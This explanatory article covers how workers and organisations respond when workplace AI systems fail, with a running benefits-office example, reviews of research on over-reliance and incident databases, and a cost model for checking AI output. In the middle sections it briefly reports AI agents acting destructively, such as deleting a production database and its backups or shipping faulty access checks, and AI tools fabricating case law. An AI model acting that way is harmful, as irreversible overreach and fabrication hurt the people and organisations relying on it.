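# How workers and organisations respond when AI systems fail at work

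## What it means for an AI system to fail at work

An AI system fails at work when its output or action is wrong, missing or harmful for the task someone used it for, such as drafting a document, sorting applications, writing software or recommending a decision. The task matters because an invented example may be harmless in a brainstorming note but do great harm in a court filing. The consequences also depend partly on the people around the system, who may catch the error, miss it, quietly fix it or pass it on.

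In an imaginary benefits office, an AI system reads each application together with the applicant's payslips and recommends a decision, eligible or not eligible, with a few lines of reasons. A caseworker signs the decision. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) notes that real welfare caseworkers have used eligibility tools that misclassified vulnerable people, denying them benefits or delaying their support.

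### Kinds of failure

If the system reads an applicant's monthly pay as £7,240 when the payslip shows £1,240, and recommends refusal, its output is wrong. If it correctly recommends approval but gives reasons so muddled that the caseworker has to rewrite them before the letter can go out, its output is non-optimal, meaning usable but worse than the worker or a better process would have produced. Non-optimal output leads to rework, the time people spend correcting, redoing or re-prompting after poor output. Whether output is wrong or non-optimal depends on the standard of the task. For example, muddled reasons are wrong if the law requires the letter to give clear ones.

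A visible failure is obvious at once, for example from an error message or a failed test. If the system crashes on a scanned payslip, the caseworker knows to do the sum by hand. A silent failure looks like success until someone checks the content of the output. The misread payslip is a silent failure because the recommendation arrives on time, in the usual format and with a plausible reason.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users of general chatbots give no overt sign that something has gone wrong. They had an AI model label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and the model marked 62,557 of them as containing a failure. Of those, 79% were "invisible", meaning the user gave no such sign, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. The invisible share can include failures that users noticed, because it counts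 people who spotted a mistake and left without comment. An abrupt, unexplained exit was the most common pattern in the data. Many conversations were also a single question and answer, with no later turn in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

Automated checks can miss a silent failure too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI system in daily production with 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks, all of which continued to pass during most of the incidents in the paper. People found the most failures by looking at the product as a user would. Because the paper selects for failures that the tests missed, it cannot show how often tests miss failures in general, but it does show that passing tests do not guarantee that a system is working.

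An escaped error is an AI error that passes human review and reaches use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an A$440,000 report by the consulting firm Deloitte that contained fabricated research and quotations, which nobody caught until after publication.

The misread payslip may be a one-off error caused by a smudged scan, or it may come from a systematic fault. For example, the system might multiply each applicant's best month by twelve, which would overstate the income of everyone with irregular hours. Correcting the file fixes a one-off error but does almost nothing to stop a systematic fault from recurring in other files. The caseworker usually cannot tell from one file which it is, so somebody has to compare cases. Software spreads such faults quickly. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, the AI agent of the app-building tool Lovable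 wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the unnoticed fault shipped in more than 170 apps.

### From the output to a changed process

When a recommendation arrives, the caseworker decides whether to open the payslips, skim the reasons, or just sign. Checking may reveal an error, but a person can also look straight at a wrong figure and see nothing odd. The caseworker then accepts the recommendation or overrides it. An override is a worker's decision to depart from the AI system's output. The matter can easily end there, with only that one file corrected.

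The remaining steps involve the office. Someone has to report the error, or only the person who noticed it will know that the system has trouble with irregular hours. Someone also has to answer for it, who could be the caseworker who signed, the manager who set the daily quota of files or the supplier that built the system. The office then has to decide whether to change the software, the instructions or the time it allows per file. If an early step is missed, later ones cannot happen. Nobody can override an error that nobody has noticed, and managers cannot fix a fault that their staff correct without telling them.

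Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, correct and stop an AI system. The caseworker's signature may not meet that standard, and it is closer to a formality if the caseworker has five minutes per file and no access to the payslips.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, can leave no time between an output and its consequences. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents involving agents, drawn from two public repositories, and sorted them into twelve modes of failure. Four of the modes concern what happens after something has gone wrong: an error goes unnoticed until it affects later actions or other people; people see the error but have no chance to stop the action in time; an attempt to stop the agent or hand the work to a human fails; or the people affected cannot undo the result. In one case, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor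 deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

All twelve modes appeared both where a person took part in every contribution and where the agent led the work. The form of the failure changed with greater autonomy, including how far it reached and whether anyone could reverse it. In the benefits office, the caseworker can still decline to sign a bad recommendation. If the system sent refusal letters itself, staff might have no chance to notice a mistake until the applicant telephoned.

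### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. This definition comes from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Reliance is whether a person follows the system's output. Lee and See separated the two because trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A caseworker who distrusts the system but has forty files to clear by Friday may follow it anyway.

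Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Both ideas come from "misuse" and "disuse", Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 terms for relying too heavily on automation and for neglecting it. Appropriate reliance, which Lee and See made the goal of design, means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output, case by case.

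| | The caseworker accepts | The caseworker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it independently. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work that included studies of pilots and cockpit automation. It differs from over-reliance in that a person can have the habit for months before it does any damage. If the eligibility system is right in 95 files out of 100 and the caseworker signs all 100 unread, 95 decisions are sound and the office looks well run. A reliance drill can expose the habit by placing known errors in the AI output and testing whether people catch them. Wang and colleagues point to earlier research in which people whose job was to check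 an automated recommendation came to accept it without the scrutiny they were there to provide. According to the same literature, when a system performs well, people rarely need to step in and so are less ready to do so when it finally fails.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to avoid an algorithm even when it does better than people, especially after seeing it err. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015 after forecasting experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred a less accurate human forecaster. A caseworker who finds the £7,240 error and ignores the system from then on may make more mistakes than before.

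### Failures in the incident record

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues studied real failures at work using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms that people submit with supporting sources, mostly news reports. They used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the incidents that happened at work from all 1,256 in the database up to November 2025. They told the model to answer "True" only if a worker or an organisation had used AI to augment, automate or manage a job task. They excluded cases that affected only customers or the public, as well as criminal uses.

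Two researchers labelled 100 incidents by hand as a test. Their agreement was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5 at first scored 0.66 against their joint labels. The team rewrote the model's instructions to remove the main sources of error, ran the same 100 incidents again and got 0.85. That score is probably a little high, since the team had tuned the instructions on those incidents. Across the whole database, GPT-5 classed 286 incidents (22.7%) as having occurred at work.

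The study's best-known figure is that 83% of workplace incidents stem from a mismatch between the AI system's traits and those workers wanted. The figure draws on a survey of 202 workers, who rated how an AI system should behave in job tasks they knew well, covering 171 tasks in all. They used twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as practical against imaginative or fast against explainable. GPT-5 then matched incidents to these tasks and found 482 matches across 214 incidents, since one incident can involve several tasks.

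A mismatch counted as a cause of an incident if the system showed a trait opposite to the one the worker needed, the incident would not have happened without that trait, and survey ratings confirmed that workers preferred the opposite trait. The model judged the first two conditions for each match by reading the news coverage. For example, when a lawyer's research tool invents a precedent, the tool is "imaginative" where lawyers wanted "practical", and a practical tool would not have made the case up.

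By this rule, a mismatch caused 179 of the 214 incidents (about 84%). The share of mismatched tasks is lower, at 378 of 482 (about 78%), because a whole incident counts as a mismatch if even one of its tasks is mismatched.

The figure depends heavily on the method. The most common mismatch by far, in 58.8% of the mismatched tasks, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, and the instructions to GPT-5 described "basic" as fast and simple even if less perfect. Almost any inaccurate output fits that description, including the misread payslip, which most people would just call an error. The selection of cases also raises the figure, because the study kept only matches in which GPT-5 judged the AI's use in the task to be the main source of the incident. The same 179 incidents make up 63% of all 286 workplace incidents, and this is a minimum because 72 of the 286 were not tested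 for mismatch. To answer the two questions, a language model also had to imagine a different course of events based on press coverage, which favours newsworthy cases. Human reviewers agreed closely with the model's answers (a kappa of 0.90), which shows that the articles were read consistently but does not prove what caused the incidents. The study states that its rule leaves room for other contributing factors.

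Legal incidents mostly involved AI systems making things up. A South African legal team, for instance, used a tool called Legal Genius AI that produced non-existent case law for an urgent court filing. Human resources incidents more often involved systems that made fast, final decisions. Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers dismissed them automatically, largely on the basis of punctuality, and penalised them for delays caused by traffic and weather. Incidents involving "fast" systems declined over the years, while those involving "imaginative" ones rose after 2022, as generative AI spread.

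The study also attributes 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, but this figure warrants more caution. The team surveyed 197 developers with AI expertise, who had not built the systems in the incidents, about the traits they would favour. Where their preferences clashed with the workers', the team counted developers as possibly responsible.

Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023), in *How Does AI Fail Us?*, identified six types of failure in 466 reported incidents from 2013 to 2023: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment. They trace incidents to the way algorithms, people and situations interact. In the benefits office, a misread payslip is a malfunction, while using a tool designed for housing support to decide disability claims would be misuse. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at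 Georgetown University, similarly divides unintentional harm into AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm. This division is useful to managers because retraining the model will not help if the fault is that nobody had time to check its output.

### How often agents still fail

Incident databases hold only failures, so they cannot give a failure rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, includes estimates of how often those agents succeed. The report grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.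 Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The other 54% may include tasks that ended well after a researcher stepped in once to redirect the agent, so it is not an error rate. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the rise could reflect better delegation rather than better agents.

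Better models fail less often, but they still fail. Potts and Sudhof tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 2,000 of their old single-question prompts. Failure rates dropped substantially. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, though the test was bound to lean that way because no user was present to reply. Even the most advanced models make errors. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

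## Why responses to AI failure at work have been studied so little

Researchers have studied how people respond to wrong advice from machines for decades, but mostly in laboratories. Besides the early cockpit studies of automation bias, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites work on medical diagnosis and on managing faults in industrial control systems. *In the Shadow of Judgment*, a systematic review of the wider research on decisions people make with AI, covers 1,493 articles from 2016 to 2024. Far fewer studies follow people doing their own jobs with a real system over months.

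### What the reviews count

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two databases for experiments that measure whether people accept right AI advice and reject wrong advice. They reduced 729 search results to 22 studies. Only two of these used participants with experience of the subject or of AI, and the other 20 used novices. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of running a real system. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise.

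Raees and Papangelis included only 22 studies in their review, but far more studies of AI errors exist. They accepted only full, peer-reviewed papers from 2018 onwards that had quantitative data from human participants and an objective measure of appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance. These rules exclude interviews, workplace observation, preprints, the older aviation research and any study that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI.

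The rules also make field studies harder. To score appropriate reliance, a researcher has to know which outputs were right. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants also made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, then chose whether to change it. That order lets the researcher tell whether the advice had any influence, but few offices work that way. A caseworker, for example, usually sees the recommendation along with the file.

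*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) is a broader review of trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that compared people's decisions with and without an algorithm's help. Of the 274 trials, 206 took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios, and 68 (about a quarter) took place in real settings. More than half were medical. Only 51 examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or lingered after people lost access to it. Wang and Baiocchi used Elicit, an AI research tool, to search for and screen papers, so the review may have missed some. Wang checked the extracted data by hand and corrected the type of setting only six times.

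Workplace trials therefore exist, but this review could include trials that did not record what people did when the algorithm was wrong. The number with such records is probably well below 68.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis. All 370 results came from laboratory or online experiments rather than the field, and 332 came from studies with a single session. The meta-analysis compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Offices rarely have scores for all three, which may explain the lack of field studies.

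Only 10 of those 74 studies told participants the correct answers as they went along. Human-AI teams did better in these studies by 0.34 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69 and no study had varied the feedback experimentally. If the difference is real, workers who learn how their cases turn out may handle AI errors better than the typical laboratory participant.

The stakes in experiments also differ from those at work. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers whose participants were crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Of the 88 papers that described the payment, 47 combined base pay with a bonus. Most of the others paid a flat amount, so their participants lost no money by accepting a wrong answer. A caseworker who accepts a wrong answer could face a complaint or a disciplinary hearing, but is also under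 pressure to clear many other files.

### Why evidence from workplaces is scarce

Responses to AI failure have been studied little partly because researchers chose to ask other questions. Yu, Shao and Mo (2026) write in *How Employees Respond to AI Performance Shortfalls* that earlier research concentrated on adoption and use. Xu, Velez and colleagues (2026) similarly present *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains* as a shift from studying the effects of using AI to studying the effects of losing it. Both descriptions are plausible, but researchers introducing a new study have some incentive to describe the field as empty, so a count of past studies would be stronger evidence.

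Employers also have reasons not to publish their failures, since a frank account could help someone bring a claim against them or draw a regulator's attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents from public databases with the filings of the companies involved to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in those filings. This is weak evidence of concealment, because the law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single failure at a large company often falls short of that. A company may also have acknowledged an incident elsewhere. Still, researchers cannot use these filings as a record of failures.

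The same study suggests that organisations using other companies' AI are especially poor sources of information. Companies' filings had already mentioned the relevant type of risk in 24% of incidents where the company had only used the system, against 58% where it had supplied it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who studied faulty risk scores at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, write that such glitches are not uncommon, but that organisations are not often open about them.

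Even an open employer may not know about most failures. If the caseworker changes £7,240 back to £1,240 and sends the right letter, the finished file may contain no trace of the error. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins studied how Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, an AI system for spotting a deadly complication of infection. Nurses did most of the work of fitting the system to the hospital, and much of that work remained hidden and undervalued. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) summarises research by Fox and colleagues at two waste-handling sites, where workers constantly made adjustments and repairs to make up for the difference between what an AI system was supposed to do and what it did.

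*Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) describes a related case in passenger transport, where frontline staff smoothed over automated decisions that passengers had not expected. This work became part of the routine without formal recognition. The decisions were operationally valid, so most were not AI failures in the strict sense, but staff could handle real failures in the same way. Some workers also have reasons to keep quiet about the errors they find.

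Incident databases miss these cases because they depend largely on the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the route into a public database to a funnel. For example, someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, and the information has to reach someone who will report it. To take invented figures, if people recognised half of all failures and reported a tenth of those, and journalists covered a tenth of the reports, only one failure in 200 would reach the database. Nobody knows the real figures. Dramatic harm to an articulate, English-speaking victim has the best chance of being recorded, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country has very little chance.

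The number of reports about an incident can also depend on how much free time one person has. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that one prolific volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident, and one such volunteer described stopping when the articles held nothing new or time ran out. Harms that build up gradually rarely produce a single event to report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children. The same would apply to an office where staff check AI output a little less each month. The 286 workplace incidents that De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues identified came from a database with these biases.

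Researchers could cause failures instead of waiting for them, but a planted error in live work can hurt someone. In medicine, wrong advice can lead to unnecessary and invasive tests. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live ultrasound scanning. But risk to patients cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers could safely use stored images to test whether wrong advice overturns a correct reading. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions*, a review of AI for diagnosing growths beneath the lining of the gut, found no study designed to test this.

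### What a short study misses

Habits take time to form, and most experiments end too soon to observe them. Wang and Baiocchi give a precise way to describe what is lost. The *immediate effect* is the difference between a person's results when the algorithm first helps them and their results without it. The *habituation effect* is the difference between having had help all along and getting it for the first time. The two add up to the *global effect*, the difference between always having help and never having it:

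global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose that, on day 60, caseworkers who have never used the eligibility system make 10 errors per 100 files, those who start using it that morning make 6, and those who have used it since day 1 make 12. The system initially reduces errors by 4, but habituation adds 6, so by day 60 caseworkers who have used it from the start make 2 more errors per 100 files than they would without it. A one-day trial would measure only the initial reduction.

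Attitudes can also change direction. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3% of the students trusted a coding assistant more after a lecture introducing it, and 16.9% trusted it less. With extended use, decreases in trust became more common relative to increases.

The technology also changes before the results of long studies appear. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) released the first draft of *Generative AI at Work*, their study of 5,172 customer support agents, in April 2023 and were still revising it in November 2024. The review by Kaur and colleagues came out in 2026 but covers papers only up to November 2023. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on some tasks doubled in seven months, so an error rate can be out of date by the time it is published.

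Findings about people probably stay accurate for longer than findings about AI systems, but they can also become outdated as error rates change. Someone who finds an error in one of every 10 files has more reason to check, and more practice at it, than someone who finds an error in one of every 200.

### Designs that could fill the gap

Four designs could produce better evidence from real work.

| Design | What it can show | What it costs | What it cannot show |
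|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural experiment**: study an unplanned failure | How people reacted in their real jobs | Little to run, but it takes luck and access to the organisation's records | How people would react to a different error |
| **Seeded errors**: plant known errors in AI output | What share of the errors people catch | Careful preparation, plus safeguards in live work | How people behave when errors are rarer or they suspect no test |
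| **Repeated diary survey**: question the same workers over days or weeks | How one person's feelings and effort change after a failure | Participants' time, and losses as people drop out | Errors that nobody noticed |
| **Blind audit**: have experts redo finished cases | How many errors escaped | Many hours of expert time | Why the worker missed them |

The Allegheny County glitch is a natural experiment on wrong output because researchers could later compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Such cases are rare, and studies of events that look similar address a different question. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) uses Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT to compare programmers there with programmers in other countries. Everyone notices when a ban removes a tool, but people can keep using a tool without noticing that its output is wrong.

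When researchers plant the errors in an AI system's output, they know the right answer every time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions sharply reduced accuracy even among very experienced radiologists. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Users of a real product might also soon stop trusting it if 30% of its suggestions were wrong. An organisation can plant errors in its own work to test how much its staff rely on AI, as long as someone removes each error before it reaches a patient or an applicant.

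Diaries can record what workers experience when AI fails. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers who had to manage without their chatbot recorded the prompt they had wanted to enter, their stress on a five-point scale and how they solved the task instead. Diaries could also be used to study wrong output, but they would capture only the errors that workers noticed. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, add that participants in long studies drop out, and that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently.

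In the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), some people reported what they did after an AI agent failed, and others said what they would do. These answers are best considered separately, because people may imagine themselves checking more carefully than they would when busy.

A blind audit is the best of the four at finding silent failures. An experienced caseworker takes a random sample of closed files and decides each one again from the payslips, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original decision. If the office has kept the recommendations, it can then count over-reliance and under-reliance as well as escaped errors. The main drawback is that a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 2% of decisions contain an escaped error, an audit of 200 files will find about four, but finding four is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. Auditors also make mistakes,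 so some files need a second opinion.

An audit is more informative if the organisation also controls who gets the system and when. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning workers to have the algorithm throughout, never have it, or gain or lose it on different dates. This separates first reactions from habits and shows whether people's unaided work has changed. The method assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial and gives a single recommendation, which chatbots do not.

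Field experiments also leave room for rival explanations. *Better Together?* (2025), which tested an algorithm in child protection, had to consider whether workers had ignored the scores, followed them mechanically, avoided them or changed their behaviour because they knew they were being watched. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* falls between a laboratory and a field experiment. In this study with Boston Consulting Group, 758 knowledge workers used their professional skills on realistic consulting tasks that were not live client work. AI improved their performance on some tasks and worsened it on others.

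### Weighing a vignette study, a vendor survey and a field study

In a vignette study, people respond to a written scenario. The University at Buffalo (2025) reported one in which more than 300 working adults read scenarios where they relied on AI for decisions. Researchers described the AI either as highly competent or in neutral terms, then told participants that it had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. Because participants were randomly assigned, the study is good evidence that the size of an error affects how much trust people report. It cannot show whether participants would have found the error themselves, because the researchers told them about it.

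Vendor surveys are useful mainly for finding out which problems people recognise. The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), which appears on the website of the workplace AI company Glean, reports that 60% of US workers rerun the same prompt in several tools because the first output was not good enough. HCAMag's *Workers’ AI errors proving costly to employers* (2026) covers a Resume.org poll of 1,146 managers, in which 70% had seen at least one AI-related error by a direct report in the past year. This figure is almost no guide to the share of work that contains errors, because a manager with thirty staff is more likely to have seen one than a manager with two. Companies that sell AI or career services may also benefit from an alarming figure, so how they worded the questions and found respondents matters more than the sample size.

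Field studies deserve the most weight as evidence of what happens in practice, but only for the outcomes they measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI assistance raised the number of customer issues that agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, while the most experienced and skilled agents saw small declines in quality. Those averages include both good and bad AI suggestions, so they cannot show what agents did when the AI was wrong. To apply such a result elsewhere, a manager needs to know which version of the system the staff used and whether anyone independently checked the finished work.

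## Deciding how much to check and what rework costs

A caseworker who opens the payslips in every file spends time on many files that contain no error. Signing the files unread saves that time but leaves someone to deal with the missed errors later. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a simple model of this choice, adapted from a theory of search that the US Navy published in 1946.

### When checking pays

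The model counts every cost in minutes and uses four quantities:

- **q** is the share of AI drafts that contain an error.
- **k** is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- **R** is the time it takes to repair an error once someone has found it.
- **c** is the time an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend it.

After V minutes of checking, the chance of having found an existing error is 1 − e^(−V/k), so each extra minute adds less than the one before. If k is 5 minutes, a checker finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

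Finding an error saves c − R minutes, because the worker has to repair it but avoids the later cost. At the start, each minute of checking finds an error in about q/k of drafts, so it saves about q(c − R)/k minutes on average. Checking is worth starting only if that saving is more than the minute it costs, which gives a threshold:

check only if q > k/(c − R)

Above the threshold, the worker should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute:

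best checking time = k × ln(q/threshold)

Lijo's example sets k at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600. In the benefits office, those 600 minutes could be the appeal, new assessment and back payment after a wrongful refusal. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, the caseworker should check each one for about 12 minutes.

The table applies the formulas to four error rates. It compares a worker who knows the true rate with one who believes it is a tenth of that.

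| True error rate | Checking time, correct belief | Files with an escaped error | Checking time, belief ten times too low | Files with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 0 min | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% |

At a true rate of 10%, the over-trusting worker appears about 12 minutes faster per file, counting the checking and repairs they skip. But they also let through about 7.6 more errors per 100 files, which add about 46 minutes per file later, for a net loss of about 33 minutes per file. A manager who sees only the time per file would rate this worker as the better of the two.

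Excessive distrust wastes less time than excessive trust. A worker who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes per file, so a worker who is unsure of the error rate should assume a high one.

### What a better model changes

When a worker correctly estimates the AI's error rate, 0.85% of files go out with an error, whether the AI is wrong in 30% of files or 1%. As the AI improves, each minute of checking finds fewer errors, so the worker checks less. This saves time but leaves the share of files with escaped errors unchanged. That share falls only once the AI's error rate drops below the threshold at which the worker stops checking.

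Making errors easier to find shortens checking and lets fewer errors escape. Suppose the system shows the payslip beside the figure it extracted, and this halves k to 2.5 minutes. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and escaped errors fall from 0.85% to 0.42%.

The result depends on whether the worker can choose how long to check. If the AI is wrong in 10% of files and a quota leaves the caseworker five minutes per file, all spent checking, 3.7% of files still contain an escaped error. Halving the AI's error rate would halve that to 1.8%. A better model therefore reduces escaped errors when checking time stays fixed, but those gains disappear if managers respond to the upgrade by raising the quota.

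An office needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold before it stops checking altogether. In Lijo's example, that takes about 352 audited drafts without a single error. If the true rate were 0.85%, 352 drafts in a row would be error-free only 5% of the time, so that result gives 95% confidence that the rate is lower. If the audit finds one error, the sample has to grow to about 560 drafts. Higher stakes also require more evidence. If a missed error lost the office 6,000 minutes, it would need about 3,600 audited drafts without an error. The drafts must come from the same kind of task, and a new version of the AI system may need a new audit.

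### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs work, and that the worker knows the costs and sets a checking time in advance. It also assumes that k stays constant, so an error nobody has found after ten minutes is as easy to find in the next minute as it was in the first. In practice, some errors are easier to find than others. A caseworker might spot a misplaced decimal point in seconds but never notice that a payslip is missing.

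When Lijo tried other detection curves, the formula for checking time no longer held, and the escape rate changed with the AI's error rate. Over-trust still never improved quality or slowed the work. If workers stop at the first error they find, the escape rate is 0.77% at a 10% error rate and 0.60% at 30%, so slightly more errors get through when the AI is more accurate.

Assuming a constant k may be too optimistic for very accurate systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so accurate output can take more work to verify. In an invented example, the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the average time to find an error doubles to 10 minutes. The threshold and the rate of escaped errors both rise to 1.7%, so twice as many errors reach applicants even though the AI makes a fifth as many.

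The costs are also hard to know. An office can measure how long repairs take, but it may never learn what a wrongful refusal cost an applicant who gave up. If it counts only its own staff time, it will set c too low and check too little.

Lijo's own experiment used AI reviewers, so it provides no direct evidence about people. An Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed short financial briefs, some with a planted wrong figure. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup of a source figure and 10 hours for each error that escaped. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave this true rate, every reviewer looked up at least one figure and no errors escaped. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviewers looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

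This supports the prediction that over-trust makes work faster and worse. But the reviewers nearly always checked everything or nothing, while the formula predicts checking to increase gradually. A complete check also found every planted error, whereas the model's detection curve implies that some are always missed. Adding an instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped, as 26 of 40 reviewers called the figure unverified and then looked up nothing.

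### Whether people respond to the price of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's suggestions affects people, in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

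When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers as the mazes became harder. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the AI's route, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where tracing a route unaided took the most effort, but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", took more work to follow and did no better than the suggestion alone. In the version that made errors most obvious, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in that version, but only 15 people saw it.

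In an experiment with 114 people, over-reliance was also lower when participants earned a bonus of 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly than when they earned one cent.

These results support the idea that people check more when checking is easier or mistakes have worse consequences for them. They do not test Lijo's formulas, because nobody varied the AI's error rate to see how checking time changed. An explanation that shows a route going through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, but few explanations at work do that. An eligibility system that misreads a payslip could give logical reasons based on the wrong income.

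Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a user study of people working with AI agents, described similar trade-offs. They decided how much to check based on the stakes, the time available, their confidence in the AI and their interest in the task. Lijo's formula does not include interest, but a lack of it could lead people to check important work too little. Some participants also began checking less without realising it, and one noticed only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

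### When the worker and the organisation want different amounts of checking

Lijo's worker considers all the consequences of an escaped error, including those for other people. Many real workers have little reason to. Suppose a wrongful refusal takes up 600 minutes of people's time in total, but the caseworker who signed it spends only 60 of them answering questions. For the caseworker, the threshold is 5/50, or 10%. At a 10% error rate, checking no longer saves them time, and all of the AI's errors get through. This decision doesn't come from bias or laziness, so training in critical thinking would not change it.

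*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict for a worker who can do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Small differences in skill can change the worker's choice abruptly, because the worker switches as soon as another option becomes slightly more attractive.

In this model, improving the AI can lower the success rate. In one illustrative setting, a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. A fairly efficient worker who is poor at checking prefers to work by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, that worker may decide that the effort saved outweighs the extra failures and delegate everything without checking. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%. Lijo's model cannot produce this result because its worker always uses the AI.

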